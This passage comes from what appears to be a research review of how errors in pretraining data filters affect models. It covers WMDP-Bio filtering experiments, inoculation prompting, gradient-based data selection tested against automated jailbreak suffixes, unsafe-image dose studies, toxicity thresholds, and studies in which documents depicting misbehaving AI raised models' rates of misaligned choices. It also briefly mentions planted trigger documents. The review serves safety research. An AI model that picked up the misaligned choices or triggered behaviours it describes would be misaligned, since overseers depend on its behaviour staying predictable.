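The four filtered models form a two-by-two design, with cleared documents included or excluded in each phase. Restoring them in the final phase raised general ability by 2.4 points in one comparison and 1.2 in the other, and did not change accuracy on the two WMDP-Bio tests on average. Restoring them in the main phase changed general ability by less than a point in either direction. Because the final phase was a tenth as long as the main phase, these results fit the suspicion that documents seen late in training have more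 effect, and that branching would overstate the effects of errors.

But most of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Without it, the gains from restoring documents in the final phase shrink to 0.9 and 0.5 points. LAMBADA seems to be an unstable measure for these models. The practice on multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score by almost 10 points, and *Deep Ignorance* gives two different starting scores for that model, 47.1 and 51.9 percent. Each combination also had only one training run, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

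The comparison also falls short of the four-arm design in which documents it restored. The classifier chose them without any careful check, so some of the 3.9 million were probably misses. Their scores could fall anywhere below 0.0105, not just in a band near the threshold. The two arms also replaced removed documents differently. Under the strong filter, the researchers repeated the remaining text, while under the weak filter they added more cleared documents to keep the share of scientific text similar. The higher general scores may reflect a richer supply of scientific text rather than the return of wrongly removed documents itself. Finally, no arm removed the harmful documents that the list had missed, so the experiment did not measure the cost of a miss.

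The choice of questions can change which filter appears to leave the model with more dangerous knowledge. On the 868 reliable questions, the model trained with the weak filter showed slightly less knowledge than the one trained with the strong filter. On the 405 questions that models can answer from the options alone, the weak-filter model scored 56.8 percent and the strong-filter model scored 49.1 percent. Someone who used the full test would have concluded that restoring the cleared documents brought back some dangerous knowledge.

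In a summary of the work, the researchers write that the results made them see underfiltering as a more common concern than overfiltering. Removing nearly a tenth of the text, most of it harmless, did little damage on most tests. This is reasonable evidence that over-removal did little harm to general ability on average. It is weaker evidence about subjects close to biology, and it provides little information about the effect of removing the marginal documents at any particular classifier threshold.

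The researchers have released a model that could help with the last point. It was trained with an extra-weak filter, for which they raised the classifier threshold to 0.5 in both phases. This removed only 0.94 percent of documents in the main phase and 2.02 percent in the final one. They do not report the model's scores alongside the others, but because it is public, anyone could run the same tests on it and on the version with a threshold of 0.0105. The comparison would still mix harmful and harmless documents, as any sweep does. The researchers have also released checkpoints from the end of the main phase, and a group with a modest budget could branch the four arms from one of them.

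### Injecting each error on purpose

A researcher can create a filter's errors at a chosen rate instead of finding them. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues did this separately for both types of error in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). Their results don't estimate the cost of a pretraining filter's errors, because they studied fine-tuning and their method doesn't remove any documents.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues worked with examples that teach a wanted and an unwanted behavior together, such as answering in French and writing everything in capitals. In inoculation prompting, developers give each example an added instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior. The model then tends to associate the capitals with the instruction and mostly stops using them when the instruction is gone. Dymkiewicz and colleagues modified the technique by pairing a small group of clean examples,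 in French without capitals, with ordinary prompts. Somebody has to decide which examples are clean, and they can mistake an example with the unwanted behavior for a clean one or fail to recognize a clean one.

To imitate a false negative, they replaced the response in an example from the clean group with one that had the unwanted behavior. To imitate a false positive, they replaced the response in an example from the other group with a clean one. The user's request and the accompanying prompt stayed the same. They tested several error rates in six combinations of model and behavior, with three seeds for each. The behaviors included harmful financial and medical advice.

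False negatives substantially increased the unwanted behavior under prompts that did not ask for it, while false positives had comparatively little effect. The error rates are percentages of each group, and the clean group made up 25 percent of the training data while the other group made up 75 percent. At equal rates, the researchers therefore changed three times as many training examples for false positives as for false negatives, so the difference per example is even larger.

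The setup largely explains why false positives did so little harm. A clean example put in the wrong group still teaches the model French, so the developer loses very little, whereas a filter deletes a harmless document along with everything the model could have learned from it. False negatives went into a small group that the researchers repeated five times to show the model how to behave by default. A missed document in a pretraining corpus gets no such emphasis.

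False positives did have some effect. When the researchers replaced up to half of the responses in the larger group, the model showed less of the unwanted behavior, even when prompted to show it. The reduction was roughly proportional to the number of responses replaced. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had used only one outcome measure.

The paired responses are the part of the experiment most worth copying, because each swap changed whether an example was harmful without changing its subject, as matched replacement is meant to do. For pretraining, a developer could have a language model write a harmless version of each miss, similar to the rewriting that Maini and colleagues did. The rewritten text would have a different style, so the developer should have the model rewrite the harmful version too.

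### Gradients as a cheaper substitute

Training runs are too expensive to repeat for every score band. Gradient-based attribution instead estimates a document's influence without training a model with and without it. A gradient is the list of small changes to a model's weights that would most quickly alter its prediction error on a given text. Write g(z) for the gradient of the error on document z, and g(u) for the gradient of the error on an unsafe response u. One training step on z, with step size η, changes the error on u by approximately

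−η × g(z) · g(u),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, training on z makes the unsafe response more likely. This holds even if z looks completely innocent.

Reddy and colleagues applied the idea to Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They computed compressed gradients with a small model, using only its last four layers to save time, and compared each example with about 43,000 unsafe responses. This took eight GPUs about an hour. They then removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe responses, and called the rest SafeTulu.

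The table shows how often each trained model complied with a harmful request after an automated attack added an optimized string of characters to it.

| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a content judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
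| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The content judge was a language model that scored each example on Maini and colleagues' written 0-to-5 scale. Removing the examples it rated worst barely helped the three smaller models, while removing the examples chosen by gradient helped all four. Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed roughly the same. Much of the text that weakened these models' safety therefore did not look harmful, and a filter based on a harm scorer would have kept it.

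Reddy and colleagues also varied the share removed, using the smaller Llama model. Attack success fell from 38.0 percent with no removal to 35.0, 33.7 and 30.3 percent when they removed 5, 10 and 20 percent of the examples, then rose to 39.0 percent when they removed 40 percent. The first fifth of the ranking was harmful on average, but removing the next fifth undid the whole improvement. They ran no random control at 40 percent, so some of the rise may come from having less data. If they had tested only 0 and 40 percent, the ranking would have looked useless. With the content judge, the best result was 35.0 percent, at 10 percent removed.

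These results come from training models on the selected data and could not have come from the gradients alone. Reddy and colleagues use the scores only to rank examples. They did not need to predict how much removing an example would change a model's error, so they left out a correction from the method they built on. A score therefore doesn't measure the cost of a miss or an over-removal, and it doesn't show where in the ranking removal stops helping.

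The ranking is only moderately reliable. In a test with mathematics problems, the researchers checked whether gradient similarity could identify which problems a model had newly learned to solve. The AUC, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen newly solved problem above a randomly chosen problem that was not newly solved, was 0.684. Random ranking would give 0.5.

The results also depend on which model supplies the gradients. After a Mistral model had learned to write insecure code and become broadly harmful as a result, its gradients distinguished insecure from secure training examples with an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.431 before that training. Gradients from an early checkpoint might therefore produce a quite different ranking from those of the finished model.

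The formula also describes a single small step, while a pretraining run consists of many thousands. It doesn't account for how documents reinforce or replace one another, so it would give two identical documents the same score even if the second added nothing. SafeTulu ranks examples only by their similarity to unsafe responses. To estimate the damage from an over-removal, a developer would need a second set of targets, such as correct answers to biology questions, and the SafeTulu experiment doesn't test whether that would work on pretraining documents.

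Gradients could still reduce the compute needed for the four-arm experiment. A developer could use them to score several bands, then run the four arms only on those where the misses or the over-removals appear most influential. At the speed Reddy and colleagues achieved, scoring a million documents similar in length to theirs would take about eight GPU-hours, compared with roughly 1,400 for one 50-billion-token branch of a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

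## What does leaving harmful documents in cost?

Several groups have trained sets of models on datasets with different amounts of unwanted material left in. Their results give a rough idea of how much damage misses do in total and whether the first misses do more damage than later ones. The second point matters because a single cost ratio works at every threshold only if every miss does the same damage.

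### Missed text on an unwanted subject

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) controlled the miss rate directly. They had a language model translate a large set of simple English children's stories into Spanish, and treated Spanish as the material to remove. Because they knew the language of every story, they could let an exact share of the Spanish past the filter. They then trained models with 64 million parameters on the English stories and the missed Spanish ones. For each model they measured forget loss, the prediction error on text from the unwanted domain. A high forget loss means the model has learned little Spanish.

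Forget loss dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories stayed in. Shilov and colleagues plot the losses at each miss rate rather than listing them, but a filter that missed 1 percent of the Spanish let the model learn noticeably more of it than a perfect filter did. That 1 percent was about 7 million of the corpus's 718 million Spanish tokens.

Part of the steepness comes from the unit of measurement. Shilov and colleagues point out that lowering a loss from 10 to 9 takes much less training than lowering it from 3 to 2. A model that has never seen Spanish can't predict even the most common words, and it learns those from the first stories. The early drop in loss therefore comes from learning the basics of the language, which may matter less than what the model learns later. For weapons knowledge, a developer would worry more about the later, harder part.

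The damage also depends on how the developer trains the model. The study mainly tested selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network for unwanted text. Text labeled as Spanish changes only that part, which the researchers set to zero after training. Unlabeled Spanish text changes mostly the same part, so deleting it removes much of what the model learned from that text. At a miss rate of 20 percent, which left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. To do as well, a filter could have missed only 0.13 percent of the Spanish. However, the method also weakened the model's English. At a miss rate of 1 percent, the finished model predicted English about as well as the filtered model had after 80 percent of its training.

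In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that missed much more, on more realistic text. They trained models with 400 million parameters, mostly on educational web pages and computer code. About 1 percent of the text came from four specialist domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They hid half of the labels at random, so the filter removed only half of the specialist text.

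They report results as a compute ratio, which accounts for later reductions in loss being harder to achieve. A ratio of 0.85 means that the model predicts specialist text as well as an unfiltered model does after 85 percent of its training. The half-labeled filter scored 0.85, so removing half of the specialist text set the model back by only 15 percent of a training run.

To tell whether the first half of the misses did more harm than the second, we need the ratio for a perfect filter. The study's own method, which is similar to gradient masking, scored 0.60 with half of the labels hidden. With all the labels present, it performs about as well as filtering, so a perfect filter should score 0.60 or lower. If so, the first half of the specialist text raised the ratio by at least 0.25, and the second half raised it by 0.15. The early misses therefore did more harm, but the difference is smaller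 than the Spanish results might lead us to expect.

In both studies, the missed documents were a random sample of the unwanted ones, unlike the documents a real scorer misses. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues list non-random labeling errors as a question for future research.

A second experiment by Shilov and colleagues resembles real misses more closely. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using the topic that Wikipedia's classifier assigned to each article. A weak filter removed only the articles labeled as biology, which made up 3.7 percent of all tokens. It left in biology that appears in articles on other subjects, such as medicine. A strict filter also removed every article on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

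The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model at predicting each kind of text. A negative number means the filtered model did better, because both filtered models were trained on other subjects in the time that filtering freed.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% |
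| General knowledge | −10% | −15% |

The material that the weak filter missed seems to have added very little to the model's knowledge of biology. Strict filtering, which removed that material along with everything else in those articles, lowered the model's knowledge of biology only from what a model reaches with 5 percent of the compute to what it reaches with 4 percent. It also made the model much worse at neighboring subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on biology to see how quickly the knowledge returned, the weakly filtered model took 325 steps to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the strictly filtered model took 350.

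Nobody counted how much biology the weak filter left in, so these results can't be used to estimate the effect of each missed document. They do show that two filters with the same target can miss very different kinds of documents. A missed Spanish story is entirely in Spanish, whereas a missed article on a hospital may contain just two sentences about bacteria.

These figures all measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small for dangerous-knowledge tests such as WMDP to be informative, and a small change in prediction error could accompany a large change in whether a model can answer a particular question.

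### Unsafe images

The most detailed measurements of how harm varies with the amount of unsafe training data left in come from image generation. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started from 7.94 million synthetic images. A safety classifier flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 percent, for content such as nudity, violence and weapons. Each trained model then produced 10,000 images from a fixed set of prompts, and the same classifier judged them.

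| Training images | Unsafe share | Number unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

In the first four rows, unsafe outputs rise steeply and then level off. Between 0 and 1.2 percent, each additional percentage point of unsafe images raised unsafe outputs by about 3.3 points. Between 1.2 and 5 percent it raised them by 1.3 points, and between 5 and 9.6 percent by 0.2. Three other safety classifiers gave different absolute rates but showed a similar pattern across the models. A second set of training runs reproduced the rates at 0, 1.2 and 9.6 percent to within 0.4 points.

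The remaining rows vary the share and the number of unsafe images separately, and only the share mattered. When 1.2 percent of the images were unsafe, a collection with 12,100 unsafe images led to about the same rate of unsafe outputs as one with 96,000, and the difference was not statistically significant. (The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the small collection's lack of variety.) When they put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million rather than 7.94 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent.

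Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller collection trained on each image more often, about 26 times in a collection of 1 million and 3 times in the full one. To check whether this repetition explained the result, the researchers trained a model on a collection with 0.6 percent unsafe images for twice as long. This doubled its exposure to both unsafe and safe images, but its rate of unsafe outputs hardly moved, from 18.4 to 18.8 percent.

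The flattening of the curve is probably real, although repetition might also explain it. No model saw more than 96,000 different unsafe images, and the full-size collections with 5 and 9.6 percent unsafe images contained copies of the same ones. But copies seem to have done about as much damage as new images, since the 12,100 images that one model saw 26 times each were as harmful as the 96,000 that another saw 3 times each.

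If damage depends on the proportion of harmful documents in the corpus, a single miss does less damage in a larger corpus, and a fixed miss rate gives the same protection at any size. But a near-constant number of planted documents can alter a model, however much clean text surrounds them. One likely reason is that their trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so clean text never teaches the model a competing response to it. Safe images of people, by contrast, do compete with what the model learns from unsafe ones.

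The model trained on 0.6 percent also shows how the curve behaves near the bottom, where most filters operate. On a smaller set of prompts, going from 0.6 to 1.2 percent added 1.6 points, or about 2.7 per percentage point, which is close to the average slope of 3.3 between 0 and 1.2 percent. Each miss therefore added roughly the same amount within this range, and the curve bent only at higher shares. If text behaves the same way, a developer whose filter leaves 0.1 percent of harmful material in a corpus and who is considering 0.05 percent could reasonably treat each miss as equally bad.

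### Unsafe outputs without unsafe training data

The model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe outputs 16.6 percent of the time. To check whether images missed by the classifier were responsible, Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter collection that admitted an image only if the original classifier and three others all rated it safe. This removed another 14.7 percent of the images, but the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6 percent. In the original collection, a majority of the three other classifiers rated only 1 percent of the images unsafe. The researchers conclude that the model can combine things it learned from safe images, for example people, knives and the color red, into an unsafe one.

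Some of the remaining risk came from other parts of the system. The text encoder turns a prompt into numbers for the image model, and at 0 percent, replacing it with one trained for safety lowered the rate to 9.6 percent. Using real web photographs instead of synthetic images raised that rate to 23.1 percent, even though the same classifier had filtered the photographs.

At the original level of contamination, 20.6 percent of outputs were unsafe. Perfect filtering would still have left 16.6 percent unsafe, so misses account for about 4 points. A developer estimating the effect of misses should therefore use the difference in rates between models rather than the rate for one model.

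Even those 4 points depend on who uses the model. Of the 10,000 prompts, 9,000 were meant to elicit unsafe images and 1,000 were harmless. On the harmless prompts, all the models produced unsafe images about 1 percent of the time, with no trend. On the prompts meant to elicit unsafe images, the rate rose from 18.3 percent with no unsafe training images to 22.8, 28.2 and 29.2 percent. This is what one would expect if unsafe images mainly teach a model how to draw certain things, since a request for a picture of a bicycle doesn't call for that knowledge. However, 1,000 harmless prompts were too few to detect an increase of a few tenths of a point.

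If one request in a hundred were adversarial, the misses at 1.2 percent would raise the overall rate of unsafe images by about 0.05 percentage points instead of 4. The choice of test prompts can therefore change the measured effect of a miss almost a hundredfold, though the developer of a public image generator may still care most about that one adversarial request.

The effect of leaving unsafe images in also varied by type of content. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the increase in unsafe outputs. Nudity made up 27.9 percent and accounted for 1.8 points, about three times as much per image. For hate and self-harm, the share of unsafe training images had no clear effect, perhaps because whether a scene is hateful depends more on context than on any particular object. Friedrich and colleagues suggest filtering most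 strictly in the categories where training examples have the most effect, which in practice means setting a different threshold for each category.

Later training reduced the benefit of filtering. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, every model produced more unsafe images. The rate for the model trained on no unsafe images rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. The gap between the models with 0 and 9.6 percent contamination narrowed from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. Measurements taken straight after pretraining may therefore overstate how much unsafe training data affects the finished product.

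The numbers themselves should not be applied to text, because these image models had no training in refusing requests and saw every picture several times, whereas a language model typically sees most of its pretraining documents only once or a few times. The finding about proportion seems most likely to apply to tendencies, such as tone or rudeness, where harmful and harmless examples shift the same response in different directions. It is less likely to apply to a specific piece of knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, because harmless documents don't contradict it, however many there are.

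### Text about misaligned AI

The best evidence on tendencies in language models comes from Tice and colleagues, whose models had 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter for text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent on the main set of questions and from 40 to 22 percent on a second set. A language model wrote the main set from sources such as articles and blog posts, and the second set from textbooks.

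They also generated documents in which an AI system behaves badly, including news articles, research papers and stories, and added them to the unfiltered data until these made up about 1 percent of it. Misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent on the article questions and stayed at 40 percent on the textbook questions.

The difference probably arises because the researchers wrote documents to match the article questions but none to match the textbook questions. Each article question had, on average, about 2,780 documents in which an AI in a similar situation took the misaligned action. These extra documents seem to have taught the model what an AI does in those particular situations without making it worse in general.

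The harm per token was higher for the added documents than for the AI text already on the web on one set of questions, and zero on the other. The web text raised misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the other set, and the added documents raised them by only 6 and 0. Those totals look like another flattening curve, but the filter had removed about 50 billion tokens and the researchers added only 5.5 billion. On the article questions, the added documents raised misaligned choices by about 1.1 points per billion tokens, compared with 0.3 for the web text.

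The two kinds of text also differ in content, since the web text includes neutral and favorable writing about AI, while every added document shows an AI misbehaving. The experiment therefore can't establish the shape of the curve, which would require training several models on different amounts of the same kind of document. Each model in the experiment was also trained only once, so an increase of 6 points could partly reflect chance.

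Timing also mattered. When the researchers added about 500 million tokens of the synthetic documents only in the last 9 percent or the last 1 percent of training, the base model changed more than when they spread ten times as many tokens throughout. A harmful document missed in the final phase probably does more harm than one missed early on, which is a reason to use a lower threshold for the data used last in training.

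### When other data outweighs the misses

The same study contains the best argument that misses can do little damage. Tice and colleagues trained another model on unfiltered data plus about 1 percent synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent on the article questions and from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions, for which the researchers had written no documents. Adding these documents reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did.

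Filtering out AI text and adding the good examples gave about the same result as adding the good examples alone. The text that had raised misaligned choices by 14 points in the first comparison made little difference once the model had seen enough examples of the opposite. Misses therefore did almost no harm in that setting, and a strict filter would have removed nearly a tenth of the corpus without improving the model's behavior.

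The model with good examples kept its advantage after the models were trained to act as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra documents about misbehaving AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. But some models that saw such documents only late in training stayed more misaligned, so a developer can't count on later training to cancel their effect.

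The models trained with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests, although some of this may be variation between runs. The behavior tests involved no real actions.

The argument works for behavior because a model can learn to prefer one response over another, but it doesn't extend to dangerous knowledge. No number of documents about responsible chemists will make a model forget a synthesis route, and Tice and colleagues say that filtering may still be needed for some technical information. For a developer who filters out insults or stories about rogue AI, however, adding a few billion tokens of good examples may improve the model's behavior more than lowering the threshold would.

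### The shape of the curve

Fine-tuning results suggest that the first errors do the most harm per error. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put examples with an unwanted behavior into the group meant to be clean, error rates of 5, 25 and 50 percent raised the behavior by 7.3, 21.4 and 36.5 points on average. The increase per percentage point of error was about 1.5 points up to 5 percent, 0.7 between 5 and 25 percent, and 0.6 between 25 and 50 percent. The results for the Spanish stories, the half-labeled specialist text and the unsafe images show the same pattern to different degrees.

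The curve may have a different shape at the beginning. In the image experiment, it was nearly a straight line until about 1 percent. It could start out flat for a skill that takes many examples to learn. Friedrich and colleagues fitted their results with a type of curve that can take any of these shapes. It fit their seven models well, but seven points are too few to tell the shapes apart.

A bend in the curve can change the best threshold considerably. Suppose that in the invented corpus of 10 million documents, the damage from m misses is

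damage = M × m ÷ (m + 2,000),

where M is the most damage that misses can do, measured in over-removals. The first 2,000 misses do half of that damage, and all the others together can do no more than the other half. The table adds this damage to the number of over-removals, for a small and a large value of M.

| Threshold | Misses | Over-removals | Total cost, M = 300,000 | Total cost, M = 1,000,000 |
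|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 51,950 | 0 | 289,000 | 963,000 |
| 0.9 | 33,950 | 2,000 | 285,000 | 946,000 |
| 0.7 | 18,950 | 17,000 | 288,000 | 922,000 |
| 0.5 | 8,950 | 57,000 | 302,000 | 874,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,950 | 152,000 | 351,000 | 816,000 |
| 0.1 | 950 | 449,000 | 546,000 | 771,000 |

With the smaller M, the best threshold is 0.9, because a moderately strict filter still leaves enough harmful text to do most of the damage, and the losses from a very strict one outweigh its benefits. With the larger M, the best threshold is 0.1, because filtering brings little benefit until most of the misses are gone.

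A developer who assumed a constant cost per miss would set the wrong threshold in both cases. They would compare an unfiltered model with one trained on perfectly filtered data and divide the damage by 51,950 misses, getting a cost ratio of 5.6 in the first case and 18.5 in the second. Both ratios lead to a threshold of 0.5. This is too strict in the first case, where it puts the total cost 6 percent above the minimum, and too lax in the second, where the total cost is 13 percent above the minimum.

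The average is misleading because it doesn't describe any particular miss. With the larger M, going from no filter to a threshold of 0.9 prevents damage equal to about 1 over-removal per miss avoided, while lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 prevents damage equal to 114. A single cost ratio is safe only over a range of thresholds where the curve is nearly straight. To check this, a developer needs at least three models trained with different amounts of the same kind of missed text, and those amounts should span the miss rates of the thresholds under consideration.

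## What does removing harmless documents cost?

Removing harmless documents can hurt a model in several ways. A filter for weapons text may also remove ordinary virology, leaving the model weaker in that field. A filter for abuse may remove so much writing about abuse that the model gets worse at recognizing it. A filter may also remove a larger share of text by or about some groups of people than of other text. Every removed document also leaves fewer tokens to train on. No single test covers all of these effects. An exam can reveal gaps in biology, but it won't show that the model has become worse at detecting slurs or predicting one dialect.

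### Two experiments with toxicity thresholds

Much of the direct evidence comes from two older studies of models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Both filtered C4 with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Jigsaw trained on annotated online comments. It scores text from 0 to 1.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained one model on all of C4 and three on versions filtered by a classifier's toxicity score. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. These thresholds are strict, since only 0.6 percent of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more. To measure toxic output, they had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5. They also measured loss (prediction error) on Wikipedia, on low-toxicity web text (scored below 0.1) and on high-toxicity web text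 (0.5 or more).

| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, harmless prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text | Loss, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

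At the strictest threshold, toxic output fell by more than half, but the model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Human raters noticed little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its writing was.

The raters also found that, after the strongest interventions, most of the outputs the classifier rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Lowering the measured toxicity rate further would partly mean training the model not to mention gay people.

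In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents the classifier rates least toxic. They fine-tuned the pretrained models on labeled examples, then tested how well the models recognized toxic text and answered questions. The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on all of C4.

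| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognizing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Below a threshold of 0.9, each further percent of the data removed lowered the question-answering score by 0.05 to 0.08 percent, with no sign that the loss was speeding up. The reduction in toxic output for each percent removed fell from about 1.6 percent between thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7 to about 1.1 percent below 0.7.

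Longpre and colleagues describe these as single-shot experiments, so the steady fall in the average score is more convincing than the results for individual subjects, which are shaky. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, the score on biomedical questions fell by 3.0 percent while the score on common-sense questions rose by 2.9 percent.

### Which documents caused the losses?

Every threshold removed both toxic and harmless documents, so neither table directly shows the effect of removing harmless ones. Longpre and colleagues say that they have no ground truth and use "toxic" for whatever triggers the classifier.

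Welbl and colleagues note that Perspective's scores are calibrated, so about one in ten texts with a score of 0.1 should be toxic. If this holds for web pages, at least 80 percent of the documents that scored between 0.05 and 0.2 were harmless. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 removed every document in this range, or 63 percent of the corpus. Loss on the least toxic text rose by 0.14 in this step, compared with 0.03 in the step from no filter to 0.2. The larger rise looks like a real effect of over-removal.

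Loss on the most toxic text followed a different pattern. It rose by 0.90 in total, and 0.54 of that came from the step to 0.2, which removed the documents the classifier was most confident were toxic. The developer largely wanted a model that is bad at predicting insults, so that part of the rise should not count as damage from over-removal.

The threshold of 0.1 removed 43 percent of the documents but barely changed the loss on the least toxic text, all of which scored below 0.1. That loss jumped only when the filter began to remove documents of that kind. A developer who tests a filter on text far from the threshold could therefore conclude that over-removals do no damage.

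The inverse filter is the closest to a test of over-removal alone, because it removed only the documents that the classifier rated most likely to be harmless. Removing them improved question answering by 1.7 percent.

Harmless documents near the threshold are probably worth more than other harmless documents. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as average, and that a separate classifier rated them higher in quality than documents with little toxicity. If the flagged 5 percent of documents are 2.5 times as long as average, they hold 12.5 percent of the text. In the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources, books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also ranked among the best written. Removing all the books, 7 percent of the text, lowered question-answering performance by 2.7 percent. A toxicity filter that misclassifies a novel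 as abuse removes a lot of well-edited prose.

### Recognizing harm

A model trained on little abusive text may recognize abuse poorly, which matters if the developer wants to use it for moderation or have it detect harm in its own answers. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, recognition got worse with each increase in filtering, and fine-tuning on labeled examples did not make up the difference. The inverse filter, which raised the proportion of toxic text without adding any, gave the best result on every recognition test. Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations. Its F1 was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most strictly filtered one.

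Text that teaches a model to recognize toxicity is often toxic itself. When it is, losing that ability is a cost of correctly removing harmful documents, so the developer should subtract the loss from the cost of a miss instead of adding it to the cost of an over-removal.

But borderline text may matter too. On C4, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 accounted for 3.4 points of the 5.2 percent drop in recognition. By the classifier's estimate, most documents in that range are harmless. Nearly all of the extra drop was on two sets of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. On the harder set, the AUC for ranking hateful text above other text fell from 81.9 to 75.6 percent. Such examples presumably resemble borderline documents more than open abuse does. On the Pile, the same threshold change lowered that AUC only from 82.8 to 81.3 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

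Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They varied the share of 4chan data from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5, with two training runs at each level.

They propose that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the training data, suppressing it also disturbs the concepts that share its space. More toxic examples should give toxicity a more separate representation, which later training can target more precisely.

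As expected, including 10 percent 4chan posts in the training data raised the raw model's toxicity score, from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100 on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups. But the model trained with 4chan became the less toxic one after the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity. One method, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. With weak steering, the model trained on C4 alone scored 36.3 and the one with 10 percent 4chan scored 16.3.

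This comparison is reasonably fair to the cleaner model. Stronger steering lowered that model's toxicity score to 28.3 but raised its loss on ordinary text to 2.72. The weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic and had a lower loss, 2.65.

For further training, the researchers also tried fine-tuning on good answers and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on Toxigen.

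| Share of 4chan | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Adding more toxic text stopped helping at 10 percent with steering and at 10 to 15 percent with further training. Above those percentages, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the model trained on C4 alone.

Because the amount of C4 never changed, over-removal did not cause these losses and gains. They suggest that correctly flagged toxic text can be useful, at least to a developer who controls how people use the model. Anyone who ran the model without steering would get more toxic output.

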